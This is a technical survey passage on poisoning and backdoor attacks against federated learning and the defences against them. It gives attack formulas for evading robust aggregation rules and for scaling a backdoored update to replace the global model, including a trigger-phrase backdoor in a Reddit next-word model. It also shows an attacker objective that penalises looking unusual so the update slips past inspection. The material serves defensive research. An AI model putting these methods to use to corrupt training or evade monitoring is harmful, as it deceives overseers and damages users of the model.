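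Krum chooses the false update because honest updates are far apart, while the false ones are identical. If the typical squared distance between an honest update and the honest mean is 1, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2, because they differ by the noise in both. A false update $z$ standard deviations off the mean is at squared distance $1 + z^2$ from each honest one, which is also 2 at $z = 1$. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. An honest update scores 39 × 2 = 78, but a false one has nine identical copies at distance zero, so it scores 30 × 2 = 60.

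By the same arithmetic, 12 attackers should fail against Krum once the shift exceeds 1.36. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, Krum still chose the update of 12 attackers who used a shift of 1.5, so real updates evidently don't match the assumptions behind this arithmetic exactly.

The result for averaging does not justify using it, because a single attacker who sends one enormous vector controls the average completely, as in the earlier examples. For cases where the server's rule is unknown, Baruch and colleagues suggest a mixed attack in which one malicious client sends such a vector and the other malicious clients send the small shift. The enormous vector corrupts the result if the server uses averaging, and if it uses a robust rule, the rule discards that vector but accepts the small shifts.

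Attackers can also hide a backdoor within the same range. They train a model with the backdoor, then clip each parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. With 12 malicious clients, a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph produced the attackers' label 81% of the time under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum. Under averaging it did so 7% of the time, no more than chance would produce with ten classes. But with a larger shift on handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time under averaging.

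A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough*, playing devil's advocate, asked whether its message was a tautology, since it shows that defences fail outside the conditions their designers assumed. The objection is partly right, because the attack exploits noise larger than Krum's guarantee allows. But the theorems don't establish how often real noise is that large. According to the paper's published abstract, the variance is high enough for the attack even on handwritten digits, which are among the easiest image data.

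Another reviewer objected that the experiments left out DRACO, a defence in which several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can compare them. DRACO makes no assumption about what false updates look like, but it suits a data centre much better than federated learning, because it needs several machines to work on the same examples and federated clients keep their data to themselves.

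### Turning the gradient around

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that a robust rule's output can be close to the honest mean and still move the model in the wrong direction. Suppose three honest clients send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for some parameter, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1. The median of all five values is −0.1, which is only 0.2 away from that mean and is a value an honest client sent. But the server subtracts the gradient, so it raises the parameter when it should lower it slightly.

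The false values don't have to be as extreme as −4. Any two numbers below −0.1 give the same median.

Inner product manipulation is an attack that tries to make the inner product (or scalar product) $\langle g, \mathbb{E}F \rangle$ of the true gradient and the rule's average output negative, so that the average step goes uphill. Xie and colleagues proved that attackers who number one fewer than the honest clients can do this to the median whenever every entry of the true gradient satisfies

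$$|g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a lower limit on the honest standard deviation of each parameter. For 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, each entry must be smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations. This eventually happens as training approaches a minimum, so the attackers only have to wait.

To get past Krum, the attackers send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number, $-\varepsilon$, since large values would fail. When the gradient is short compared with the noise, this reversed vector lies near the middle of the honest updates, closer to most of them than they are to one another. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the proof requires more than 52 honest clients and nearly as many attackers, but fewer were enough in practice. Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 clients and started the attack at the 100th pass over the data. Training failed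 with 12 attackers against the median and 11 against Krum.

They say that the earlier theorems are not wrong. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) notes that the attack's main weakness is the number of malicious clients it needs. Both proofs assume that almost half the group is malicious.

### Searching for the strongest attack

An attacker who knows the rule can do better than a fixed recipe. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem that the attacker solves anew in each round. Let $w$ be the model the server would compute without an attack and $w'$ the one it computes with it. For each parameter, $s_j$ is +1 if the parameter would have risen and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses the false updates to maximise

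$$s^{\top}(w - w')$$

In words, the attacker pushes every parameter as far as possible against the direction in which it was about to move.

The attacker's problem has an exact solution for the trimmed mean. If a parameter would have risen without the attack, all malicious clients send values below the smallest honest one. If it would have fallen, they send values above the largest. The distance beyond the honest values does not affect the result. In the seven-client example from the previous section, two false values of −20 lowered the trimmed mean to 0.97, and two values of 0.8 have the same effect without standing out. An attacker who sees only its own clients' updates estimates the mean and standard deviation from them, then draws values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

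To attack Krum, the attacker starts from the current global model, moves every parameter a distance $\lambda$ in the wrong direction and has the other malicious clients send near-copies. The attacker can run Krum itself, so it starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum picks the false model. In a test on handwritten digits, this raised the error rate under Krum from 11% to 75%. The default setup had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with data that differed moderately between clients.

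Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, presented at a security conference in 2021, noticed that the halving wastes strength. If Krum would accept any $\lambda$ up to 2.4 and the search starts at 10, it tries 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, then stops at about half of what was possible. Their own search goes back up after a success, in ever smaller steps. They write the false update as

$$\tilde V = \bar V + \gamma P$$

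where $\bar V$ is the mean of the honest updates the attacker knows, $P$ is a fixed harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the strength. They tried three directions, namely the reversed mean, the reversed signs of its entries, and the negative standard deviations. If the attacker knows the rule, it searches for the $\gamma$ that does the most damage under that rule. The best direction depends on the data, and the attacker can find it by simulating a small federated system on its own machines.

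For an attacker who doesn't know the rule, they propose two limits on $\gamma$. Min-Max requires the false update to be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \|\tilde V - V_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|V_i - V_j\|$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \|\tilde V - V_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

By the identity in the previous section, a vector's sum of squared distances to the honest updates depends only on its distance from their mean. Min-Sum therefore allows the false update to be exactly as far from the honest mean as the furthest honest update.

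With the five honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, an attacker who wants to lower the result can send a value as low as 0.9 under Min-Max, because the most distant pair is 0.3 apart and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Min-Sum allows a value as low as 0.88, because the furthest honest value is 0.16 from the mean of 1.04. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter limit, but it is looser in this small example. If two malicious clients both send 0.9, Krum returns 0.9, whereas it returned 1.0 when they sent −20.

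The next table shows part of their results for CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The attackers saw only their own clients' data. Apart from the accuracy without an attack, the figures are accuracy losses in percentage points. In the "Tailored" attack, the attackers know the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
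| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

The tailored attack reduces Krum's accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, with as few as 5% of clients malicious. Against Bulyan and the median, an attack that doesn't use knowledge of the aggregation rule was slightly more effective. The tailored attack is therefore not the worst case, presumably because it fixes one direction and optimizes only one round ahead.

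A NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether the attackers in *A Little Is Enough* could see honest updates, which was unclear in its evaluation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested both cases in the same experiments. With access to the honest updates, the attack reduced accuracy by 22.8 points under the trimmed mean and 33.8 under Bulyan, compared with 19.4 and 30.0 without it. The ten malicious clients' own data are evidently enough to estimate the honest updates reasonably well.

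### Attackers that do not communicate

All the attacks described so far need the malicious clients to agree on what to send. If 20% of a million phones are malicious, the attacker has to coordinate 200,000 devices in every round, and the traffic could reveal them. *XFED*, from April 2026, removes this need. In its scenario, malware infects the devices and each copy works alone.

A lone attacker can compute an honest update $V$ but has no others to compare it with, so it can't directly measure how much honest updates vary. XFED estimates this variation from how much the global model changes between rounds, assuming that after enough rounds those changes are about as large as the differences between honest clients. For each parameter, the attacker takes the median of all past changes and adds $\lambda$ times their median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. The experiments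 used $\lambda = 4$.

Suppose one parameter changed by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.11 in five rounds. The median is 0.11 and the distances from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.19 and 0, with a median of 0.01. The result is 0.11 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.15, and the odd round with 0.30 hardly affects it. The length of the vector of these numbers over all parameters is the strength $\mu$. In the more successful version of the attack, the client then sends

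$$V - \mu\,\frac{V}{\|V\|}$$

which points the opposite way from the honest update if $\mu$ is larger than the update's length.

With 20% of clients malicious, XFED did about as well as the coordinated attacks against the older rules. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by 12 points under the median, 15 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under MultiKrum, compared with 14, 21 and 12 for Fang's attack. XFED did much better than the coordinated attacks against newer defences. It lowered accuracy by 81 points under SignGuard, compared with 25 for Min-Max, and by 79 under FLAME, compared with 34. Working alone may even help attackers against some defences. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, which makes sense when attackers all send the same thing. On the digits, accuracy under FoolsGold fell by 4 points with Min-Max and by 36 with XFED.

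FLTrust was the one defence that resisted the attack, losing only 7 points on the digits. Its server uses a small trusted dataset to compute a reference gradient, then checks each update against it. The XFED paper objects that a server holding client data violates the basic principle of federated learning. This is fair if the data come from clients, but a server could sometimes collect or buy its own small dataset. XFED removes the need for communication, but the attacker still has to infect a fifth of the clients.

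### Tests that flatter a defence

A new defence usually comes with a table showing that it withstands A Little Is Enough, inner product manipulation and perhaps Fang's attack. The table means little unless it gives the strength of each attack, because attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes $z$ as lying between 0 and 1. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) tests its defence at a single setting, $z = 1.5$ with 30% of clients malicious, on handwritten digits.

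Computing $z$ from the formula can produce a weaker attack than choosing it by hand. The formula gives the largest shift that still controls the median, and with few attackers that shift is tiny. For two malicious clients among ten, it gives $\Phi(z) < 4/8$, so $z = 0$. The attackers then send their best estimate of the honest mean, which helps training, so withstanding the attack is not evidence that a defence is robust. *FedSECA* (2024) found that the value computed from the number of clients had no effect in its setting of a few organisations, and instead used a value slightly above 1, chosen by trial.

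Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that their version of A Little Is Enough computes $z$ from the total number of clients and the number of malicious ones. For ten malicious clients among 50, the corrected formula gives 0.25 and the preprint's gives 0.47. The original CIFAR-10 experiment used $z = 1$ with the same share of attackers, so some of Min-Max and Min-Sum's lead in the table above is probably due to a weak baseline. In one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, on shopping records with Krum, A Little Is Enough raised accuracy by about 16 points, which they attribute to the small noise acting as a regulariser.

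An adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence, is a better test. Defences that do well against standard attacks often fail against it. Centred clipping, for instance, limits how far each update can be from the previous round's aggregate. Combined with momentum (a running average of each client's past gradients), it worked well against both A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation. Özfatura and colleagues called this "a false sense of security" and designed an attack that also uses the previous aggregate, which the server broadcasts to everyone, as a reference point. The attack places false updates where clipping doesn't remove them, and it reduced accuracy by up to 33%.

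Fang and colleagues proposed defences that use a validation dataset to check how much each update worsens the model, but reported that one of them worked only in some cases. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then found a simple way around these defences. To score an update, the server runs a robust rule with and without it and compares the results. If all the malicious clients send enormous vectors, the robust rule removes them either way, so leaving one out changes almost nothing, and a malicious update scores about the same as an honest one. The server then accepts some of the enormous vectors. On handwritten digits, the attack reduced accuracy by 84 points.

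Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested their own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), against an attack designed specifically for it. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those that lie furthest out along it. The tailored attack was the most damaging of those they tried, and DnC lost 6.1 points to it on the CIFAR-10 task in the table, whereas the best of the earlier rules lost 36.8 points to its own worst attack. DnC's guarantee assumes that honest clients have similar data, and the server has to supply the number of malicious clients, as it does for Krum. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) drops the second requirement and studies a server that knows neither the attackers' strategy nor their number.

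## Attacks that hide among clients with different data

A robust rule can harm the model even when every client is honest. Suppose five honest clients with different data send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is 4, but the median is 0, and Krum also returns 0 because the three zeros lie closest together. If the two clients that sent 10 hold the only pictures of some class, and the rule ignores their updates every round, the model never learns that class.

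Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested this on handwritten digits. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common had 500 times as many examples as the rarest. They then sorted the examples by digit and divided them among the clients. With no attacker, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%.

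The last three figures overstate how well the models learned, because the test set had the same uneven proportions as the training data. The three most common digits made up 87.5% of it, so a model that recognised only those three would score 87.5% on this test and 30% on a balanced one. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

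Larger batches reduce the random noise in each client's gradient, but they don't solve this problem. A client that holds only sevens still computes a gradient for sevens, however many examples it uses.

### Copying an honest client

The mimic attack worsens such an imbalance, or creates one if the data had none. All malicious clients pick the same honest client and send exactly what it sends. Suppose seven honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The median is 10. If two malicious clients copy one of the zeros, there are five zeros and four tens, so the median drops to 0, while the mean drops only from 5.7 to 4.4.

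To choose their target, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass over the data. They find the direction in which these updates vary most and pick a client whose updates lie far out along it.

In the test, a balanced set of digits was sorted and divided among 20 honest clients, so that each held about half the examples of one digit. Five malicious clients then copied one honest client, which raised the share of clients sending updates for that digit from about two in 20 to seven in 25. Accuracy under Krum was 37.3%, compared with 90.4% when the data were shuffled. Accuracy under the median fell from 90.8% to 64.3%, while accuracy under averaging hardly changed, from 93.2% to 92.7%.

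Each copy looks exactly like a real client's update, so Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the server can't filter the copies out. But six identical vectors would be easy to spot, so a careful attacker would add a little noise. The attacker also has to read an honest client's update in every round. An attacker who can't do that could presumably train on data similar to the target's instead.

### Mixing updates before choosing

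Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the robust rule sees them:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of $s$ updates each, usually two.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies the robust rule to these averages.

With the values 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 and buckets of two, one client is left over and forms its own bucket. A shuffle might give (0, 10), (0, 10) and (0), whose averages are 5, 5 and 0, with a median of 5. The median is 5 in four-fifths of all possible shuffles and 0 in the rest, so over many rounds it averages 4, which is the true mean.

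Bucketing with buckets of size $s$ divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, but one malicious update corrupts its whole bucket, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of $s$. With buckets of two, five attackers among 25 clients can corrupt five of 13 buckets, or 38%. The proof for Krum with bucketing requires this share to stay below 25%, which may be why Krum remained weak against the mimic attack in the tests. All the accuracies below are for clients with different data and a bucket size of two.

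| Rule | No attacker, rare digits | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Same, with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing works only on average, since an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers over many buckets. Their nearest-neighbour mixing deterministically replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ nearest ones. In the five-client example with $f=1$, each 0 becomes (0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/4 = 2.5 and each 10 becomes 5, so the median rises from 0 to 2.5.

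With $f=2$, however, each 0 is averaged only with the other zeros, and the median is 0 again. A server that has to allow for two attackers can't give weight to two clients who disagree with all the others.

Allouah and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy over five attacks. With no attack, averaging reached 98.0%.

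| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

These are the highest accuracies reached during training, so the final models may have been worse. Even so, mixing is clearly better here, and bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. Krum kept 86.8% accuracy under the mimic attack, the mildest of the five against it. The 37.3% in the earlier test therefore depended heavily on how that test divided the data.

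The theory explains less of this improvement than one might expect. If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ (its worst squared error relative to the honest variance), mixing brings the coefficient to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

With one attacker among 1,000 clients, mixing lowers the upper bound for Krum from 5.8 to about 0.05. With four attackers among 17 clients, the fraction is about 2.5, so mixing raises the bound.

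### Using earlier rounds

Mixing compares clients within one round, but the attack in *A Little Is Enough* works across rounds, by repeating an error too small to stand out in any of them. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that any method that doesn't track which client sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all have this weakness.

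Their remedy is momentum, computed by each client. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, client $i$ sends a running average:

$$m_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,g_i^{t} + \beta\, m_i^{t-1}$$

The noise in an honest client's updates changes from round to round and mostly cancels out, while a repeated error stays the same size. With $\beta = 0.9$ and independent noise between rounds, the standard deviation of that noise falls to about 23% of the original. A false shift of one original standard deviation then lies 4.4 new standard deviations from the mean, where a robust rule can recognise it. Attackers can shrink the shift to fit the new spread, but then it does less harm.

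Momentum doesn't remove differences that come from the clients' data, because these persist from round to round. Momentum requires the same clients to return, which suits a group of hospitals better than millions of phones. If different clients could be malicious in each round, no algorithm could avoid the remaining error, even with a full record of past rounds.

The same paper introduced centred clipping, which uses the previous round's aggregate $v$ as a reference point. The server subtracts $v$ from each update, shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$, and adds the average difference to $v$. In the earlier seven-client example (0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and two false values of −20), with $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the clipped differences are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5 and −0.5. They average about −0.11, so the new aggregate is about 0.89.

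Clipping keeps part of every update, which explains why it did well with rare digits and against the mimic attack. In the example with 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, clipping gives 3.6 if it starts from $v = 4$ with a radius of 5. But someone has to choose the radius, and the guarantee holds only if at most 10% of clients are malicious. Özfatura and colleagues, whose attack exploited the reference point, also proposed an improved defence that takes about as much computation as clipping.

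*SpectralKrum*, from December 2025, relies more on earlier rounds. The server stores the last 50 aggregates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It compares new updates only along those directions, selects some with Krum's scores, and discards any selected update with too large a component in other directions. The test used CIFAR-10 photographs divided very unevenly among 100 clients. Ten took part in each round, and the main results are for two attackers.

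The simpler geometric median had the highest mean accuracy during training, at 53.1% averaged over six attacks and a run without an attack. The trimmed mean reached 52.4%, SpectralKrum 46.4% and Krum 26.4%. SpectralKrum did better than the geometric median under an attack designed to evade defences of its type, with 49.7% compared with 39.6%. When attackers trained on wrong labels, SpectralKrum reached only 39.0%, compared with 57.1% for the geometric median. SpectralKrum also took 1.3 seconds per round to combine the updates, while the geometric median took 0.08 seconds.

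Krum reached 26.8% accuracy with no attacker and between 26.4% and 27.8% under the six attacks, so differences between honest clients caused nearly all of its accuracy loss. The comparison leaves out plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the better rules lose when nobody attacks.

### The error that no rule can remove

Uncertainty about which clients are honest limits training as a whole, just as it limits every aggregation rule in a single round. Suppose eight of ten clients have data for which the best value of a single parameter is 0, and the other two have, or pretend to have, data for which it is 10. The best value overall is 2 if the two are honest and 0 if they are malicious. If the server chooses 1, its error is 1 in either case. Any other choice gives a larger error in one of the cases.

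Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be the limit on the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. For any training method, there are clients within this limit for which the squared length of the remaining gradient is at least

$$\frac{\delta \zeta^2}{4}$$

In the example, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\zeta^2 = 20$, which gives 1. Only fewer attackers, more similar clients or information from outside the updates can reduce this error. More rounds, larger batches or a better rule can't, because they don't give the server the information it needs to tell the two cases apart.

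This uncertainty harms honest minorities. A rule with a finite robustness coefficient must ignore $f$ clients completely whenever the other $n-f$ agree exactly. In a consortium of 20 hospitals that guards against three attackers, the rule could ignore three honest hospitals whose patients have a condition the others never see, even though those patients might be the main reason to invite these hospitals.

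The lower bound describes a worst case, and there is a way around it when one model can fit every client's data. Near such a model, all honest gradients shrink to zero together, so attackers stand out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach a point where the gradient vanishes, provided that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_j - \nabla f\|^2 \le B^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2, \qquad B^2 < \frac{1}{60c\delta}$$

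where $f_j$ is the loss of client $j$, $f$ is the average honest loss and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. With 10% malicious clients and $c = 1$, the typical difference between clients must be less than 41% of the length of the average gradient. They found that $B^2$ falls as networks get larger, which is encouraging for large models. But size doesn't help if clients want different answers to the same input, as when two people finish the same sentence with different words.

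### A reference of the server's own

A server with some data of its own has outside information. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give each client's update $g_i$ a trust score by comparing it with $g_0$, the server's own update from its small, clean "root" dataset:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their scores. Rescaling removes the advantage of very large updates, and updates that point away from the server's own get no weight.

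FLTrust can work when most clients are malicious because the server doesn't rely on a majority of them. Cao and colleagues reported a 4% error rate on handwritten digits with fewer than 100 root examples and 60% of clients malicious, using an attack designed against FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error rate without an attack. However, in the version of the digits used for this result, the classes are divided evenly among clients, which makes it an easy case for a single reference.

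If the server's update is (1, 0), an attacker who sends (−1, 0) gets a score of 0, and so does an honest client whose unusual data give (0, 1). Cao and colleagues say that FLTrust works well as long as the root data don't differ too much from the clients' data overall. That condition doesn't protect a small group of clients, because a root set of 100 examples can represent the whole population well and still include no data like theirs.

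*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the reference into clients' updates instead of discarding them. The further an update points away from the reference, the larger the reference's share. At a middle setting of the basic formula, the client with (0, 1) contributes (0.5, 0.5), while the reference completely replaces the attacker's (−1, 0). The unusual client now has some influence, though half of its contribution comes from the reference data.

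*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives each group of similar clients its own root dataset. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest grouping keyboard users by state, for instance, because people in Wisconsin write more like each other than like people in Alabama. A local server applies FLTrust within each group, and a central server combines the groups' results. The simplest version combines them by plain averaging.

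FoggyTrust was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients in ten groups, where half of each client's pictures came from its group's main class. Under two of Fang and colleagues' attacks, its accuracy was more than 50% higher than FLTrust's in relative terms. But the version of FLTrust in this test was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than originally published, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. FoggyTrust also had ten times as much root data as FLTrust, since each group got 100 examples. When the groups shared 100 examples instead, FoggyTrust's accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%.

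A more realistic test used wildlife photographs from three African nature projects, one each in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with ten clients per project. Under one of the attacks, FLTrust fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while FoggyTrust fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. But plain averaging did best both with and without attacks, which Rassou and Gonzalez call counter-intuitive. Training lasted only 200 rounds. The test shows that local references can prevent much of the harm done by a single unsuitable reference, but it gives no evidence that either defence was worth using on these data.

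### Voting by groups

A server can also train a separate model for each group of clients instead of combining all the updates into one model. FLCert, an earlier method, assigns clients to groups at random and classifies each input by a vote among the groups' models. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. If 14 models vote for the right answer and five for the most popular wrong one, the right answer leads by nine votes. Each attacker can switch at most one vote from the right answer to the wrong one, which cuts the lead by two, so the right answer still wins against any four attackers. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the right answer's lead is large enough to withstand a given number of attackers, whatever they do.

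Random groups work badly when clients share no classes, because a group may contain no client with a particular class. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes each group as varied as possible. Every client first trains briefly and sends an update, which the server uses to sort the clients into types with similar data. The server then builds each group by taking one client of each type.

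The test used 100 clients of five types. Each type held examples of two of the ten digits, with no overlap between types. The server formed 20 groups of five clients. With 50 examples per client and no attackers, CARVY-FL reached 90.2% accuracy and FLCert 89.7%. Grouping similar clients together gave only 26.7%, because each model was trained on only two digits. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients for CARVY-FL and up to two for FLCert.

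The advantage disappeared when about half the groups contained an attacker. In a backdoor test, eight attackers succeeded far less often against CARVY-FL than against FLCert, but ten or eleven sometimes succeeded more often against CARVY-FL. Nakada and colleagues spread the attackers over as many groups as possible in CARVY-FL, while FLCert's random assignment put ten attackers in 8.7 groups on average.

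The certificate also assumes that attackers don't affect the grouping. FLCert groups clients by their identifiers, so a false update can't change the groups. CARVY-FL groups clients by their updates, and Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could influence which type the server assigns to the attacker. One false update might also change how the server sorts other clients, which the certificate doesn't cover.

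All five types in the test had 20 clients, so every group could include one of each. CARVY-FL sets the number of groups by the size of the largest type. If one type had only three clients, its digits would appear in the training data of only three of the 20 groups, and the 17 models that had not learned those digits would outvote the three that had.

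## A hidden behaviour planted by one participant

Most of the attacks described so far are meant to make the model worse, and many need at least a fifth of the clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can plant a backdoor in one round.

### Replacing the whole model

Suppose the server averages ten updates. The attacker starts from the current global model $G$ and trains it on ordinary examples mixed with mislabelled ones, such as green cars labelled "bird". The resulting model $X$ performs its normal task but also has the backdoor. If the attacker sent the difference $X - G$ like any other client, the server would divide it by ten and most of the backdoor would disappear.

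The attacker therefore works backwards from the model it wants. Let $\tilde L$ be the model it submits and $L_1, \dots, L_9$ the honest ones. The next global model is

$$G' = G + \frac{1}{10}\left[(\tilde L - G) + \sum_{i=1}^{9}(L_i - G)\right]$$

Setting $G' = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\tilde L - G = 10\,(X - G) - \sum_{i=1}^{9}(L_i - G) \approx 10\,(X - G)$$

In model replacement, the attacker chooses an update that will turn the averaged model into its own backdoored model. It can't see the honest updates, but late in training they mostly cancel out, so it can leave them out of the calculation. The algebra is the same as in the 2017 proof about weighted sums.

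Suppose a parameter is 2.00 in the global model and 2.30 in the attacker's, and the nine honest changes add up to 0.10. Without scaling, the new value is 2.00 + (0.30 + 0.10)/10 = 2.04. If the attacker multiplies its change by ten, the new value is 2.00 + (3.00 + 0.10)/10 = 2.31, close to the attacker's 2.30.

The right scaling factor depends on the server's settings. In the paper's image experiment, ten clients took part in each round, but the server added only a hundredth of the sum of their updates to the model, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can raise it from round to round and check how well the backdoor works. Secure aggregation makes the attack easier because it hides the scaled-up update from the server.

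### Backdoors that need no change to the input

A semantic backdoor responds to a feature already in the input, such as the colour of a car, so the attacker does not need to add a mark. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to fool an unmodified model, but a semantic backdoor would work without changing any of them.

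The image experiment used CIFAR-10 and three features: green cars (30 pictures), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). The attacker held all the pictures with the chosen feature except three kept for testing. It labelled its pictures "bird" and put 20 of them in each training batch of 64. It also trained more slowly than the other clients, to keep its model close to the global model.

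The second experiment trained a next-word model on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". To do this, the attacker replaced the ends of ordinary text sequences with the full sentence and trained the model to predict only the last word.

In both experiments, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately after one malicious update, and accuracy on the main task did not change. Training on the mislabelled data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. The image test was narrow, however, because the 1,000 test pictures for each feature were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs.

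The backdoors faded at different speeds over the next 95 rounds. The striped-wall backdoor faded more slowly than the green-car one, probably because the honest clients' pictures were more like the green cars. Even a weak word backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. Early in training, large updates from honest clients quickly overwrote a backdoor, but one planted when the model had nearly converged tended to last a long time.

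An attacker with several clients can plant the backdoor again whenever the server picks one of them. On images, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, eight of about 80,000 clients were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed 400 clients to match this according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, according to its results.

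Bagdasaryan and colleagues also considered a server that can inspect updates. Their attacker adds a penalty to its training objective for looking unusual:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on both ordinary and backdoor examples. The second term can be any measure the server uses, such as the distance from the global model. Krum makes the attack even easier because it returns a single client's model, so the attacker only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one, without scaling it.

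### Limiting the size of updates

Model replacement needs a very large update, which suggests a simple defence. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping, where the server shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ to length $M$:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \|\Delta\|/M)}$$

With 30 clients in a round and $M = 3$, one attacker can move the model by a distance of at most 0.1. The attacker in the tests knew this limit and trained its backdoor to stay within it.

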